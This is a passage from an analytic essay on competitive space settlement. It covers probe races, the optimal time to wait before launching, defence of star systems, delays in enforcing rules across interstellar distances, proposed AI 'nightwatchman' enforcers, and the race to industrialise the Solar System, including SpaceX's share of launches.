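The poorer group might try sending fewer, faster probes. Suppose there are 100 target systems, and that group A can use 800 times the mass of one probe while group B can use 200 times. If both target all 100 systems, A's probes travel at γ = 8 and B's at γ = 2, and A wins them all. B could instead target only ten systems and send probes to them at γ = 20. If A can see this, it sends its own probes to those ten at γ = 21, which uses 210 and leaves 590 for the other ninety, where B has sent nothing.

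B's plan works only if A doesn't know about it. A would need 2,000 to reach every system at γ = 20, but it has only 800, so it can match B at no more than forty systems. If B picks its ten targets at random and in secret, it can expect to win about six of them.

Secrecy is therefore very valuable to the weaker group, which might refuse to sign an agreement requiring everyone to announce their launches unless it got a guaranteed share in return. Openness usually reassures rivals, but here it takes away the weaker group's only chance.

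The race becomes a gamble when both groups' probes already travel as fast as they can survive. Extra energy no longer makes a probe arrive earlier, and each group can only hope that the other's probe breaks down on the way. Sandberg thinks this could lead groups to launch probes that will probably fail. They might also launch huge numbers of them, like lottery tickets, since doubling the number of probes roughly doubles a group's odds. This is the case r = 1 in Wei Dai's contest model, where the players use up a lot of resources. Sandberg thinks more launches might use up any amount of resources in two situations, this one and a route so dangerous that a group has to send vast numbers of probes to get one through.

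### Taking the nearby stars first

The poorer group has another option if its rival is careless. In Sandberg's example, group 1 has 80% of a solar system's resources and group 2 has the other 20%. Both want to reach a destination 200 light years away. Group 1 launches immediately at 0.83 of light speed and arrives after 240 years. Group 2 can reach only 0.55 of light speed, so it would arrive after 361 years if it also launched immediately.

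Instead, group 2 first sends probes to its surroundings, where each cubic light year contains 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources. The volume it controls grows with the cube of time. After about twelve years it holds everything within 6.6 light years, which is nearly five solar systems' worth and six times what group 1 started with. It then uses all of this to race to the destination and arrives 214 years after the start, 26 years ahead of group 1. If it gathers resources for less than 7 years, it can't go fast enough to win, and if it gathers them for more than 40 years, it leaves too late.

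This calculation assumes that group 2 can use what it finds immediately. Sandberg mentions an earlier estimate that it might take about 40 years to put new resources to use, and with a delay that long, group 2 would lose the race. The delay hardly matters over longer distances. To reach a destination a million light years away, group 1 would need 1.2 million years at its original speed, and group 2 would arrive about 190,000 years earlier even if it spent centuries on preparations.

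Group 1 loses only because it makes what Sandberg calls a major strategic mistake. It had more resources, so it could have claimed the same nearby stars first and then launched for the distant target. If both groups understand this, both will start with whatever is closest. Much of the race for distant galaxies would then happen near home, perhaps even before anyone left the Solar System, because each group's starting share depends on who builds industry here.

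Gathering resources on the way can help even a civilisation with no rivals. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. Armstrong calculated for Sandberg's report that a probe launched at half the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now about 4 billion light years away. If it stopped every billion years to build a new launcher and accelerate again, it could reach galaxies now 7.5 billion light years away, which would put about six times as many galaxies within range. Faster probes gain less from stopping.

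### When a later probe arrives first

A group might also do better by waiting until it can build a faster ship. In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) described an incentive trap in which nobody sets out because everyone expects a later ship to overtake them. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) goes further and postulates, without proof, that a later probe will always arrive sooner. But Kennedy had found that if speeds grow at a steady rate, one departure time gives the shortest total time to arrival. A ship that leaves then will beat ships that leave earlier or later, as Kennedy (2013) pointed out in *The Wait Calculation*.

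If speeds double every *h* years and a trip would take τ₀ years today, someone who waits *t* years will arrive after

t + τ₀ · 2^(−t/h)

years. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to leave is when the trip itself would take h/ln 2 years. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, compared the speed of a steam locomotive in 1804 with that of the Voyager 1 spacecraft and got a doubling time of 15 years. At that rate, waiting stops being worthwhile once the trip takes about 22 years. If it would take 100 years today, it is best to wait 33 years and arrive after 55. Heller does not claim that the trend will continue, and near the speed of light it can't.

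Sandberg gives a rule for two probes whose speeds are already known. If the later one leaves *d* years after the earlier one, it arrives first at any distance greater than

L = d / (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

where *L* is in light years, *v₁* is the speed of the earlier probe and *v₂* that of the later one, both as fractions of light speed. The table gives this distance for a later probe that travels at 0.99.

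| Speed of the earlier probe | Overtaken after a 100-year delay | Overtaken after a million-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 light years | 1 million light years |
| 0.8 | 417 light years | 4.2 million light years |
| 0.9 | 990 light years | 9.9 million light years |
| 0.98 | 9,700 light years | 97 million light years |

A group that waited a million years while a rival left at half the speed of light would lose the whole Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years across. It would still win the race to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, which is 2.5 million light years away.

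Armstrong used this kind of reasoning to argue that a civilisation should take its time. Trips to most reachable galaxies last billions of years, so a 0.1% gain in speed saves millions of years, and a million years of research to achieve it would be worthwhile. Starlight would go unused in the meantime, but the loss would be very small because nearly all of a star's energy is still in its mass.

A million years is also the long end of MacAskill's range for the long reflection. Even if a rival left at the start of that period at 0.98 of light speed, the later probes would overtake the rival's after 97 million light years. A sphere of that radius contains about one five-millionth of the reachable universe, or roughly 4,000 of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. At Ord's rate of loss, cosmic expansion would put about four million galaxies out of reach during the million years, a thousand times as many.

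However, this only shows that it is safe to wait while a rival sends out one kind of probe and never improves it. The early group could launch a second wave when faster designs appear, using far more resources and starting from settlements closer to the distant targets. When Armstrong made his argument online, one reader objected that people who left early could copy or steal the faster designs that others stayed behind to develop. The patient group would then lose its speed advantage. Its rival may also have taken over the Solar System in the meantime, which might leave the patient group without enough resources to launch at all.

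Waiting is much safer if everyone does it. Sandberg thinks rational competitors might all stay at home until technology stops improving, because early ships risk being overtaken. But then the richer group wins. The poorer group can foresee this, so it has a reason to leave early and in secret, even with worse probes.

Once progress has stopped, a short head start can be enough to win. Over 1,000 light years, a probe at γ = 96 arrives only 20 days after light that left at the same time. If it leaves three weeks before its rivals, nothing they build can arrive first. Over a billion light years, the same probe falls 54,000 years behind light, so a rival whose probes could survive higher speeds might leave thousands of years later and still win. A late start therefore does the most damage at nearby stars, which are also the ones a group needs first.

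Despite his low cost estimates, Sandberg thinks it could be harmful to let anyone settle space however they liked. Like Hanson, he thinks settlers would have to agree on rules before they are too far apart to enforce them. He also thinks most of the value of the universe's resources comes from using them in the very distant future, and that settlers who used them up too early, because of a conflict or a badly designed incentive, could reduce that value by a factor of 10³⁰.

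## Whether the first interstellar launch ends the choice for everyone else

A race needs at least two parties, but a single party can break a pause. Suppose that most of humanity has agreed to deliberate before settling space. Three years into the deliberation, a company launches self-replicating probes at every star in the Milky Way, at 90% of the speed of light, and everyone else finds out a year later. (The launcher could just as well be a state or an AI system.) The people who waited may have lost three different things:

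- Material foreclosure means that the resources are gone, because the company has used them up or because nobody can take them back.
- Political foreclosure means that no authority can reach the settlers to make them obey.
- Moral foreclosure means that nobody, including the settlers, can correct the settlers' values any more.

Each can happen without the others. No one can control or persuade a religious sect that flies to one distant galaxy and ignores all messages, but the sect has left about 20 billion other galaxies alone. If the company's probes instead claim every star and then wait for humanity to decide what to do with them, rivals have lost the stars, but humanity's decision still determines how they are used.

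### Holding a star against attackers

The company's rivals might try to take the stars back. Their chances depend on whether star systems are defence-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than seizing it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay in the series *Better Futures*, MacAskill says this is more likely than not, though he isn't confident.

His first reason is that an attacker has to move its forces across many light years, or millions between galaxies, and the defender would probably see them coming well in advance. The attacker also can't aim from far away, because it sees its target as it was years ago and the defender can keep moving things at random. A defender could surround its system with dust, which would make a fast approach very dangerous. At 99% of light speed, a milligram of dust hits a ship with the energy of about 130 tonnes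 of TNT. As a last resort, the defender can threaten to destroy whatever the attacker came for, which is the threat Sandberg relies on.

The warning may be shorter than it sounds, because the light that reveals an attack also takes time to arrive. If a fleet leaves from *D* light years away at a fraction *v* of light speed, the defender has D/v − D years between seeing it leave and meeting it. From 10 light years away, that is ten years at half the speed of light but only 37 days at 99%. The defender would have 25,000 years' notice of a fleet coming from Andromeda at 99%. Dust helps the defender by forcing attackers to slow down. Even without dust, an attacker would have to brake to capture a place, though not to destroy it.

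Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, concludes instead that attackers will have the advantage in conflicts between stars. Stone points out that countries took thousands of years to build and that nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. MacAskill uses the same weapons as an example of defence dominance, because even a much stronger country doesn't want to attack one that can retaliate with them. Both can be right because, as Sandberg admits, such threats only deter attackers who want resources. If people on Earth learned that the company's settlers were torturing billions of minds, the settlers' threat to blow the place up might not deter them from attacking.

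MacAskill acknowledges that defenders have lost their advantage before, when new weapons overcame castles and trenches, though this might stop happening once there is nothing left to invent. He also doesn't estimate how large the defender's advantage would be, so it is unclear whether one star system could hold out against the combined industry of a thousand.

His arguments also apply best to a settlement that has had time to prepare. A probe that landed last year has no dust cloud and very little industry. It might not stay weak for long, since a Dyson swarm takes only 31 years to build in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. If rivals needed 30 years to build probes that travel at 99% of light speed, they could still overtake the company's probes beyond about 300 light years. But at the nearest star, the settlers would have had almost 30 years to build before anyone challenged them.

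If stars are defence-dominant, MacAskill expects their first division to shape everything afterwards, even if owners later trade or give some away. Under a finders-keepers rule, whoever is most powerful when settlement begins could stay powerful indefinitely. He adds in a footnote that this alone would not fix the future, because ideas can spread through a society even if property never changes hands.

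### Why enforcement arrives too late

Armstrong, Sandberg and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, considered what happens when police chase criminals through space, or when a powerful group tries to restrain a weaker one. They assumed people will be able to expand their manufacturing to use any new resources, and to copy natural processes, including some in the mind. If so, any reasonably large group in space can escape or expand fairly easily. They thought competing groups would most likely either flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light or expand in all directions to claim as much as possible.

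Armstrong and Sandberg had already pointed out that a government might also expand just to stop other groups from escaping. This is awkward for anyone who wants the government to enforce the long reflection, since it was supposed to prevent expansion.

Once settlers have left, the delay in enforcing rules on them depends only on distance and speed. If a settlement *D* light years away breaks a rule, the news takes *D* years to get home. Enforcers who leave immediately at 90% of light speed need another *D*/0.9 years, so they arrive about 2.1 × *D* years after the offence.

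| Where the settlers are | Distance (light years) | Years to send an order and get a reply | Years from offence to arrival of enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.2 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| A star in the same part of the galaxy | 100 | 200 | 211 |
| Across the Milky Way | 50,000 | 100,000 | 106,000 |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million | 5 million | 5.3 million |

Settlers more than about 15 light years away could start a Dyson swarm on the day of the offence and, at Armstrong and Sandberg's rate of construction, finish it before the enforcers arrived. The enforcers might then be much too weak to impose the rules.

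Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star takes 17 times as long. The paper also questions whether anyone would travel to punish an aggressor, since doing so would take a lot of resources and the aggressor's neighbours would rather strengthen their own defences. Delay is also a problem for private agreements. If someone in Andromeda breaks an agreement with someone on Earth, the one on Earth may keep honouring their side for more than two million years before finding out.

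Governments would keep legal authority over the company's probes but might be unable to exercise it. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, explains that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space but makes them responsible for supervising their companies there. States also keep jurisdiction over the objects and people they launch. Ownership covers things constructed on a celestial body, which might include the copies a probe makes of itself. But Haqq-Misra thinks continuous supervision may be impractical even for a settlement on Mars, and that sending inspectors to other stars may be infeasible. Communication delays may force a mission to make some of its own decisions. As a working hypothesis, he also expects some or all of the major spacefaring states to oppose any new international body with power over space activities.

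A government can lose control of settlers much closer than that. In a comment under the post, Stone recalls Daniel Deudney's argument that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be a point of no return, because it would develop its own culture and act as it liked. A radio message takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, so the speed of light would not be the obstacle. Earth might lose control for political reasons and later regain it. A government's last good opportunity to control settlers bound for a place a thousand light years away is before launch, while it can still refuse permission or decide what the probe must carry.

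### Probes that wait for instructions

The company could claim the stars without deciding in advance what to do with them. Shulman suggested that probes could carry an instruction to obey later orders, and MacAskill imagines that the probes could build an array of radio telescopes at their destination to receive those orders.

Orders would often arrive in time, since they travel faster than the probes. If people at home reflect for *T* years after a launch and then send their decision, it reaches the destination before the probe does at any distance greater than

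T · v / (1 − v)

light years, where *v* is the probe's speed as a fraction of light speed. For a reflection of 10,000 years and the company's probes, this is 90,000 light years. The decision would therefore come late throughout the Milky Way, and settlers at the nearest stars would have to sit idle for almost the whole 10,000 years. For probes sent to other galaxies at 99% of light speed, the distance is 990,000 light years, so the decision would reach Andromeda first. Even if people took a million years, it would come late only within 99 million light years, a tiny part of the reachable universe. They would have to keep repeating the message, because a single transmission would pass by before the probe had landed and built its receiver.

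An instruction to wait is useful only if it survives. Copying errors are probably the easiest problem to solve. Suppose a probe keeps three copies of its instructions and regularly corrects each bit by majority vote, and that one bit in a billion flips between checks. A bit goes wrong only if at least two copies fail in the same place, which has a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁸. A program of 10¹⁵ bits would then have an error at about one check in 330. With seven copies, it would have one at about one check in 3 × 10¹⁹. An AI system's goals could also change as it learns, so MacAskill suggests storing the original system and reloading it to check its successors. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

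A perfect copy also preserves any mistake in the original. Forethought's researchers discuss this problem in relation to their proposal to require every probe leaving the Solar System to carry a superintelligent AI enforcer. They call the enforcer a nightwatchman, after Robert Nozick's idea of a state limited to protecting people from force and fraud and enforcing contracts. It would stay stronger than anything else in the settlement, enforce a short list of rules and stop new probes from leaving without a copy of itself. It would also accept new rules from legitimate authorities.

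If all the nightwatchmen shared a design, one bug could affect every settlement. Using many designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty, and one faulty design might be enough to let a settlement go rogue. For example, if each design had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, a single shared design would have a 1% chance of failing everywhere. With a hundred independent designs, there would be a 63% chance that at least one failed.

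Tampering is harder to prevent than copying errors. Settlers might try to disable the nightwatchman, so it would probably have to watch every large industrial site and any new AI they build. Orders from home are also a weak point, because a probe that obeys whoever holds the right cryptographic key will obey a dictator who seizes it. Forethought's researchers see a risk that bad actors will change the rules if that is too easy, and that early mistakes will become permanent if it is too hard. They would probably oppose their own proposal unless there were strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code.

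If the company regretted its launch after a year, it could redirect only the probes built to accept new orders. It is less clear what should happen if the settlers came to reject the order to wait. An enforcer would stop them whether they had gone wrong or had noticed something that everyone at home had missed, and in the second case the order itself would cause moral foreclosure. Without an enforcer, they might fix their own values in place, as in MacAskill's example of someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting this.

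So moral foreclosure is avoidable, but that depends mostly on whoever launches first. A company that broke the pause in its third year probably wouldn't build probes that obeyed the people it had refused to wait for. Sending nightwatchmen after its probes might not work, because Forethought's researchers expect that rogue settlements could outrun or overpower the nightwatchmen.

### Dangers that one settlement could create for all the others

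Stone thinks settlers beyond anyone's control could destroy a galactic civilisation, which would be much worse than keeping their stars for themselves. Spreading into space protects people against an asteroid or a nuclear war on one planet, but Stone lists dangers that might destroy a civilisation of any size. Someone could build self-replicating weapons that search the galaxy for life and kill it. Strange matter, a hypothetical and more stable form of matter, might convert ordinary matter on contact. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical shift of space itself to a lower-energy state, would spread at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. Stone is sure that self-replicating machines are possible and gives a 75% chance that they could end a galactic civilisation. Stone gives vacuum decay a 50% chance of being physically possible.

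Stone's argument then depends on the number of star systems. To use invented figures, if each of 100 billion systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of starting such a disaster, the galaxy would face a risk of about 10% per century and have less than a 1% chance of surviving fifty centuries. Preventing this would require a government that spread at least as fast as the settlers and that nobody could overthrow or evade. It would also have to know every route to disaster, watch for people taking one and be able to stop them. Stone says this more or less describes God, and wants no interstellar travel until someone has solved the problem.

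Many readers disagreed. Buck expected people to find a way to enforce laws, perhaps with AI systems that travel with the settlers and monitor them, which is close to what Forethought proposed a year later. Sharmake thought settlers could defend themselves against most of the dangers on the list, including self-replicating weapons, and that the rest relied on shaky physics, and suggested a milder title about unacknowledged tail risks. Lukas Finnveden questioned the idea that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

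Jelle Donders hoped that no disaster could catch all settlers, reasoning that probes flying in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light separate at nearly twice that speed. Dan Keys pointed out that speeds do not add that way in relativity. Two probes that each leave home at 0.7 of light speed move at only 0.94 of light speed relative to each other, and a signal or a disaster can still pass between them. Donders accepted that vacuum decay would destroy everything except, at most, a thin shell of settlers travelling ahead of it.

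Stone explained in the comments that "probably" in the title meant just over 50%, but went further in the post, calling a disaster effectively certain if such dangers exist. That is too strong. The total risk approaches certainty if the risk in each period stays constant, but not if settlers keep reducing it quickly enough, as in Ord's example of a risk that shrinks by a tenth every century. And if nobody can trigger vacuum decay, having more reckless settlements doesn't increase the risk of it. Damon Binder, whom Forethought's researchers cite, puts the chance that a civilisation with fully developed technology could trigger it at about 25%.

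That is still a large probability for an event that would kill everyone within its reach. It would also make political foreclosure much more dangerous, because people who stayed at home and kept their share of the universe could lose it to a settlement they could not supervise. Any settlement could also create suffering without such speculative physics, and the more independent settlements there are, the more likely it is that at least one will.

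### What a late party could still keep

Political foreclosure has the best support, because it follows from the speed of light and the distances between stars, which impose a delay that better technology at home would not remove. Material foreclosure is less certain, because it depends on defenders having the advantage over attackers and on how many places the launcher reaches first. Moral foreclosure depends mainly on how the launcher builds its probes and on whether Hanson or Shulman is right about how much values drift afterwards.

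A party that finishes reflecting late could therefore still get most of the universe. The simplest case is that the launcher only wanted to escape, like the sect with its one galaxy. Another is that the launcher's probes will obey the eventual decision.

The late party might also overtake the company's probes if they were slow. If the company's probes travelled at 90% of light speed, and the late party waited 10,000 years and then launched at 99%, it would lose the Milky Way but could reach nearly every other galaxy first. If defenders have the advantage, it could then hold what it reached. But this assumes the company doesn't send out faster probes from the many millions of stars it could own by then.

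The late party also needs enough energy to launch probes. A few hours of a Dyson swarm's output would be enough, so even people who had lost every other star could send them, unless the company had already taken Mercury and most of the Sun's light.

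## A race to industrialise the Solar System

If one company controlled Mercury and most of the Sun's light, nobody else could power a large interstellar launch without its permission. The company would have won the contest for the reachable universe before the first probe left, so an agreement about interstellar launches would come too late. Whether anyone could get that far ahead depends on how fast industry can grow in space and whether rivals can follow.

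### From one factory to a Dyson swarm

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which 1.7 × 10¹⁷, or one part in 2.2 billion, reach Earth. People use roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts from all sources, so the Sun emits about 19 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. Unlike these measurements, claims about how people might capture more of the Sun's power are forecasts.

The owner of a Dyson swarm, a group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, could use the first collector while building the second. Capturing all of the Sun's light at Earth's distance would take 2.8 × 10²³ square metres of collectors, about 550 million times the area of Earth's surface.

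Rockets could not carry all the mines, refineries, factories and robots needed to industrialise the Solar System, so this equipment would have to copy itself from local material, as a self-replicating probe would. Growing from the power humanity uses now to the Sun's whole output requires about 44 doublings, which would take about 44 years if industry doubled yearly and less than four if it doubled monthly.

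Taking Mercury apart would be infeasible without this kind of growth. Lifting all its material out of its gravity takes at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which humanity would take nearly three billion years to use at its present rate. A complete swarm would collect that much energy in 78 minutes.

Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself, and one that could make nearly all of its own parts would not be enough. If half of Mercury became collectors, and a billionth of their mass were chips or other parts that only Earth can make, delivering those parts would take more than 1.6 billion rocket flights carrying 100 tonnes each. Jordan Stone, who has rebuilt the model behind Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year plan, points out that it leaves out the work of refining materials and building infrastructure. But Stone also thinks advanced robots would need far less than the plan's five years to turn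 rock into collectors, so the 31-year estimate could be too short or too long.

Stone would mine asteroids instead of Mercury and says they contain more than enough material, but that is doubtful for a full swarm. The main asteroid belt's total mass is about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg. If all of it became silicon panels a millimetre thick, roughly the thickness Stone has in mind, they would catch about 0.4% of the Sun's light at Earth's distance. A full swarm would need panels a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, or much closer orbits. The belt could still supply a thousandth of a swarm, which would produce far more power than all the power stations on Earth combined.

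### What a head start is worth

Suppose two groups build the same kind of industry from the same starting size. It doubles every *D* years, and the leader starts *L* years before the follower. While both are growing, the leader has

2^(L/D)

times as much as the follower. The table shows what a lead of one year is worth. Its last column assumes that they go on until nothing is left to claim, and that nobody fights or makes a deal.

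| Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4× | 59% |
| 1 year | 2× | 67% |
| 6 months | 4× | 80% |
| 3 months | 16× | 94% |
| 1 month | 4,096× | 99.98% |

With enough material, a follower who doubles every month would finish a swarm only a year after the leader. But when the leader has taken nearly all the material, the follower has only about one four-thousandth of it.

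The same formula gives the cost of catching up immediately. In Stone's version of the race, the leader's collectors grow to about 80 times their original area in four years, which implies a doubling roughly every seven and a half months. If the leader began with $500 million, a rival who noticed four years later would need $40 billion to catch up, and might not be able to build and launch that much hardware in time.

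The follower may grow faster, though, especially by copying what the leader had to invent. A group that starts a year late but doubles every ten months, while the leader doubles every twelve, draws level five years after it starts. That would be soon enough if the whole job takes 44 doublings, but only if the leader's growth stayed that slow.

Nobody knows what the doubling time would be. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimates that physical capital, such as machines and buildings, would double in about a year just after AI can do all human work. He later added that faster doubling becomes more plausible if AI has first improved itself a great deal. At one doubling a year, a follower one year behind would still have a third of everything.

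### Stone's three stages of competition

Stone thinks one party could take control of humanity's long-term future at any of three stages. The first is on Earth, through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody wins there, the competition moves to the Solar System, where someone could win by controlling a Dyson swarm. If nobody wins there either, it moves to the rest of the galaxy. Stone guesses that the long-term future is about 70% determined in the first stage and 30% in the second, with almost nothing left for the third.

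The number for the third stage is low because a would-be conqueror who builds a swarm around the Sun has advantages over one who sends a craft to build a swarm at Alpha Centauri. The first needs fewer resources to start and soon has far more energy for launches. They may also be able to interfere with the other's mission while the craft still depends on power from home. So even someone who wants the whole galaxy should begin in the Solar System, much as Sandberg's poorer group did better by taking nearby resources first.

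According to Stone, even a thousandth of a Dyson swarm would produce 700 million times as much energy as Earth. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts, which is 19 billion times what humanity uses and 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. If Stone is comparing the swarm with human energy use, the figure implies that the swarm turns only about 4% of the light it catches into usable power. The exact ratio hardly affects the argument, since any of these would give the swarm's owner far more energy than everyone on Earth combined.

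Stone thinks construction could begin between 2035 and 2060 and take between 20 and 60 years. These dates are based partly on an unpublished model. When Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked where the confidence in them came from, Stone agreed that they were a subjective opinion and not well justified. Kokotajlo thought construction might go much faster. A colony of a million tonnes would have to grow by 14 orders of magnitude to match Mercury's mass, which would take about four years if it doubled every month and waste heat didn't limit its growth.

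He also thought Stone was tracking the wrong growth curve, because if people can build self-replicating industry in space, they can presumably build it on Earth too. Every country with the technology would then be growing as fast as possible. A one-year gap would be decisive, so no capable rival would allow one. He compared waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. Stone replied that a weaker country could still overtake the leader by moving its effort into space while others concentrated on Earth. The weaker country might already have mines and factories in space, or its rivals might be too busy surviving to invest in anything distant.

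Secrecy would help, and Stone gives about a 20% chance that someone could disguise the early stages as ordinary asteroid mining, though not for long. Another reader doubted this because so little of the technology exists. The reader said that people now writing papers about space mining are about as close to an autonomous industry in the asteroid belt as a medieval blacksmith was to a gigafactory, and that closing the gap quickly would take a joint effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide. The reader also doubted that one party could dominate permanently when it had to send power and data between planets and protect its equipment from radiation.

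Stone has another reason to expect a single winner. Collectors close to the Sun shade those behind them, so each owner has a reason to move inwards until the heat becomes too much. At a tenth of Earth's distance, sunlight is a hundred times as strong, and a flat black panel would reach about 770 °C, above the melting point of aluminium. The owner with the most heat-resistant design might therefore get all the light. But this would matter only late in the race, because an inner swarm that catches 0.1% of the Sun's output dims the light for everybody else by 0.1%. By the time it catches most of the output, the others will have had years to object.

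Davidson objected that the second stage might add very little. He thought Earth had room for so much growth that one country could become dominant without going to space. He couldn't tell whether Stone had found anything special about the Solar System or was describing fast growth in general. Stone accepted that the two threats were similar, but thought space might favour the first mover for extra reasons, such as the chance to shut others out.

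### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Under ordinary exponential growth, a country with 60% of world output keeps 60% if everyone grows at the same rate. Davidson's argument is that AI could change this. A country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, so growth itself would speed up as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

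where *Y₀* is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose one country begins with 60% of world output and everyone else, acting together, has 40%. By the time the country has grown tenfold it has 86%, and by the time it has grown a hundredfold it has 98%. It would not have attacked anyone. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much, in which case none of this happens.

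Even if it does, a country with less than half of world output can't manage it alone, because the others can trade with each other and become the larger economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

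Breaking off trade would hurt, since no country can make advanced chips by itself, but a leader might accept a few bad months if growth was fast enough to make up for them. Davidson worries more that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their systems' advice abroad. An AI might direct workers in a German factory as they built better robots, and those robots would then build more in Germany. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow everyone else only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader expected leaks to stop once AI systems did the research and no human knew the secrets. With a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small nation might then outgrow the world, as long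 as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

Davidson ends his argument with space, which answers part of his objection to Stone. A country with better technology might reach 90% of world output, but its share would fall once it ran out of things to invent and the others caught up. If the countries divided up the Solar System in proportion to output while it was still at 90%, it would get 90% of the resources and might keep them after its technological lead had gone. It wouldn't need any special advantage in space. Davidson leaves open whether there is one, for example whether a country with 60% of output could grab more than 90% of the Solar System.

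*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, draws a comparison with Russia's territorial expansion. Cossacks in Moscow's service crossed the Urals in the early 1580s and reached the Pacific in 1639. Siberia still makes up about three quarters of Russia's land, long after Moscow lost any advantage it had in the seventeenth century. Siberia's existing peoples had to pay tribute in furs, whereas the asteroids have no inhabitants to resist or exploit. The comparison is good evidence that a country can keep territory after losing the advantage that won it. It is weaker evidence that territory brings power, because Russia has about a ninth of the world's land but only a few per cent of its economic output. Solar energy in space might be worth more than Siberian land, but only to someone who has the machines to use it.

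Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. If it started with $1 trillion of physical capital that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else has now. If its capital doubled every year instead, it would have only $1.7 trillion by then. He thinks it is plausible but unlikely that a company will outgrow the world, partly because a government would have strong reasons to step in.

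### One company's share of launches

Any industry in space will need rockets to launch its first machines from Earth, and the launch business is already concentrated. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, calculate that SpaceX carried close to 80% of all the mass that reached orbit in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2014, and 94% of the mass in the American market. A summary of their paper, Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), calls the 94% a share of launches, but the paper measures mass. SpaceX had about 52% of the world's launches, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026), a note for investors. The two world figures imply that the average SpaceX launch carried almost four times as much mass as the average launch by others.

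These shares measure actual launches, so they don't show how much SpaceX's rivals could launch if they had to. In 2025, 72% of SpaceX's launches carried satellites for its own internet service, Starlink. Marcuzzi and Terzi think SpaceX got ahead by launching for itself in this way. A reusable rocket pays off only if it flies often, but there were too few customers for that, so SpaceX created the demand itself. It then learned from each flight and lowered its costs, which made the next flight easier to justify.

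They compare SpaceX to the East India Companies, which European governments used to trade and project power across oceans they could not govern. The English company's charter of 1600 let it make treaties, run territories and wage war. Like those companies, SpaceX serves both public and private purposes, works where law is weak and has a near-monopoly. The US government also depends on SpaceX and is competing with a rival state, so it has little reason to hold the company back. In 2025, after President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts, its chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire the capsule that the United States relied on to reach the International Space Station.

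Britain took decades to regain control of the East India Company. Parliament installed a Governor-General in 1773 and ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813, but the government did not take over its territories until 1858. Marcuzzi and Terzi therefore want governments to act before they become too dependent. They doubt that any government will deliberately slow its champion during a race, so they suggest measures such as paying for a second launch provider, putting conditions in public contracts and taking a seat on the board. *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also warns that relying on one provider weakens the government's bargaining position and leaves the armed forces exposed if supply fails.

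The comparison works better for dependence than for conquest. Much of the English company's later power came from ruling and taxing people in India, and asteroids have no inhabitants to rule or tax. Marcuzzi and Terzi accept this difference, but think a space company would accumulate power in the same way without a population to rule. They also accept that a leading company can lose its position. They cite an estimate that SpaceX is about ten years ahead of its competitors, but the Dutch company that once dominated the Asian trade was effectively bankrupt by 1795. Aerospace Corporation (2026) describes SpaceX's Starship and Blue Origin's New Glenn as rivals among very large rockets, and says both companies are still trying to lower the cost per kilogram.

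Launch prices give some idea of how far off large-scale industry in space is. Marcuzzi and Terzi put the average cost of sending a kilogram to low orbit at less than $4,000 in 2025. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, data centres in orbit could compete with a fast build-out on Earth at around $100 per kilogram, if servers and cooling systems also became somewhat lighter. Reaching that price would require up to a 40-fold fall, which would only make it economical to launch machines built on Earth. These satellites could fund better rockets and robots, but they couldn't make copies of themselves.

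### Whether a launch leader could shut rivals out

A leader with a small lead could make it last by preventing everyone else from launching. One fear is that it might do this with space debris. Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, considers both accidental and deliberate build-ups of debris.

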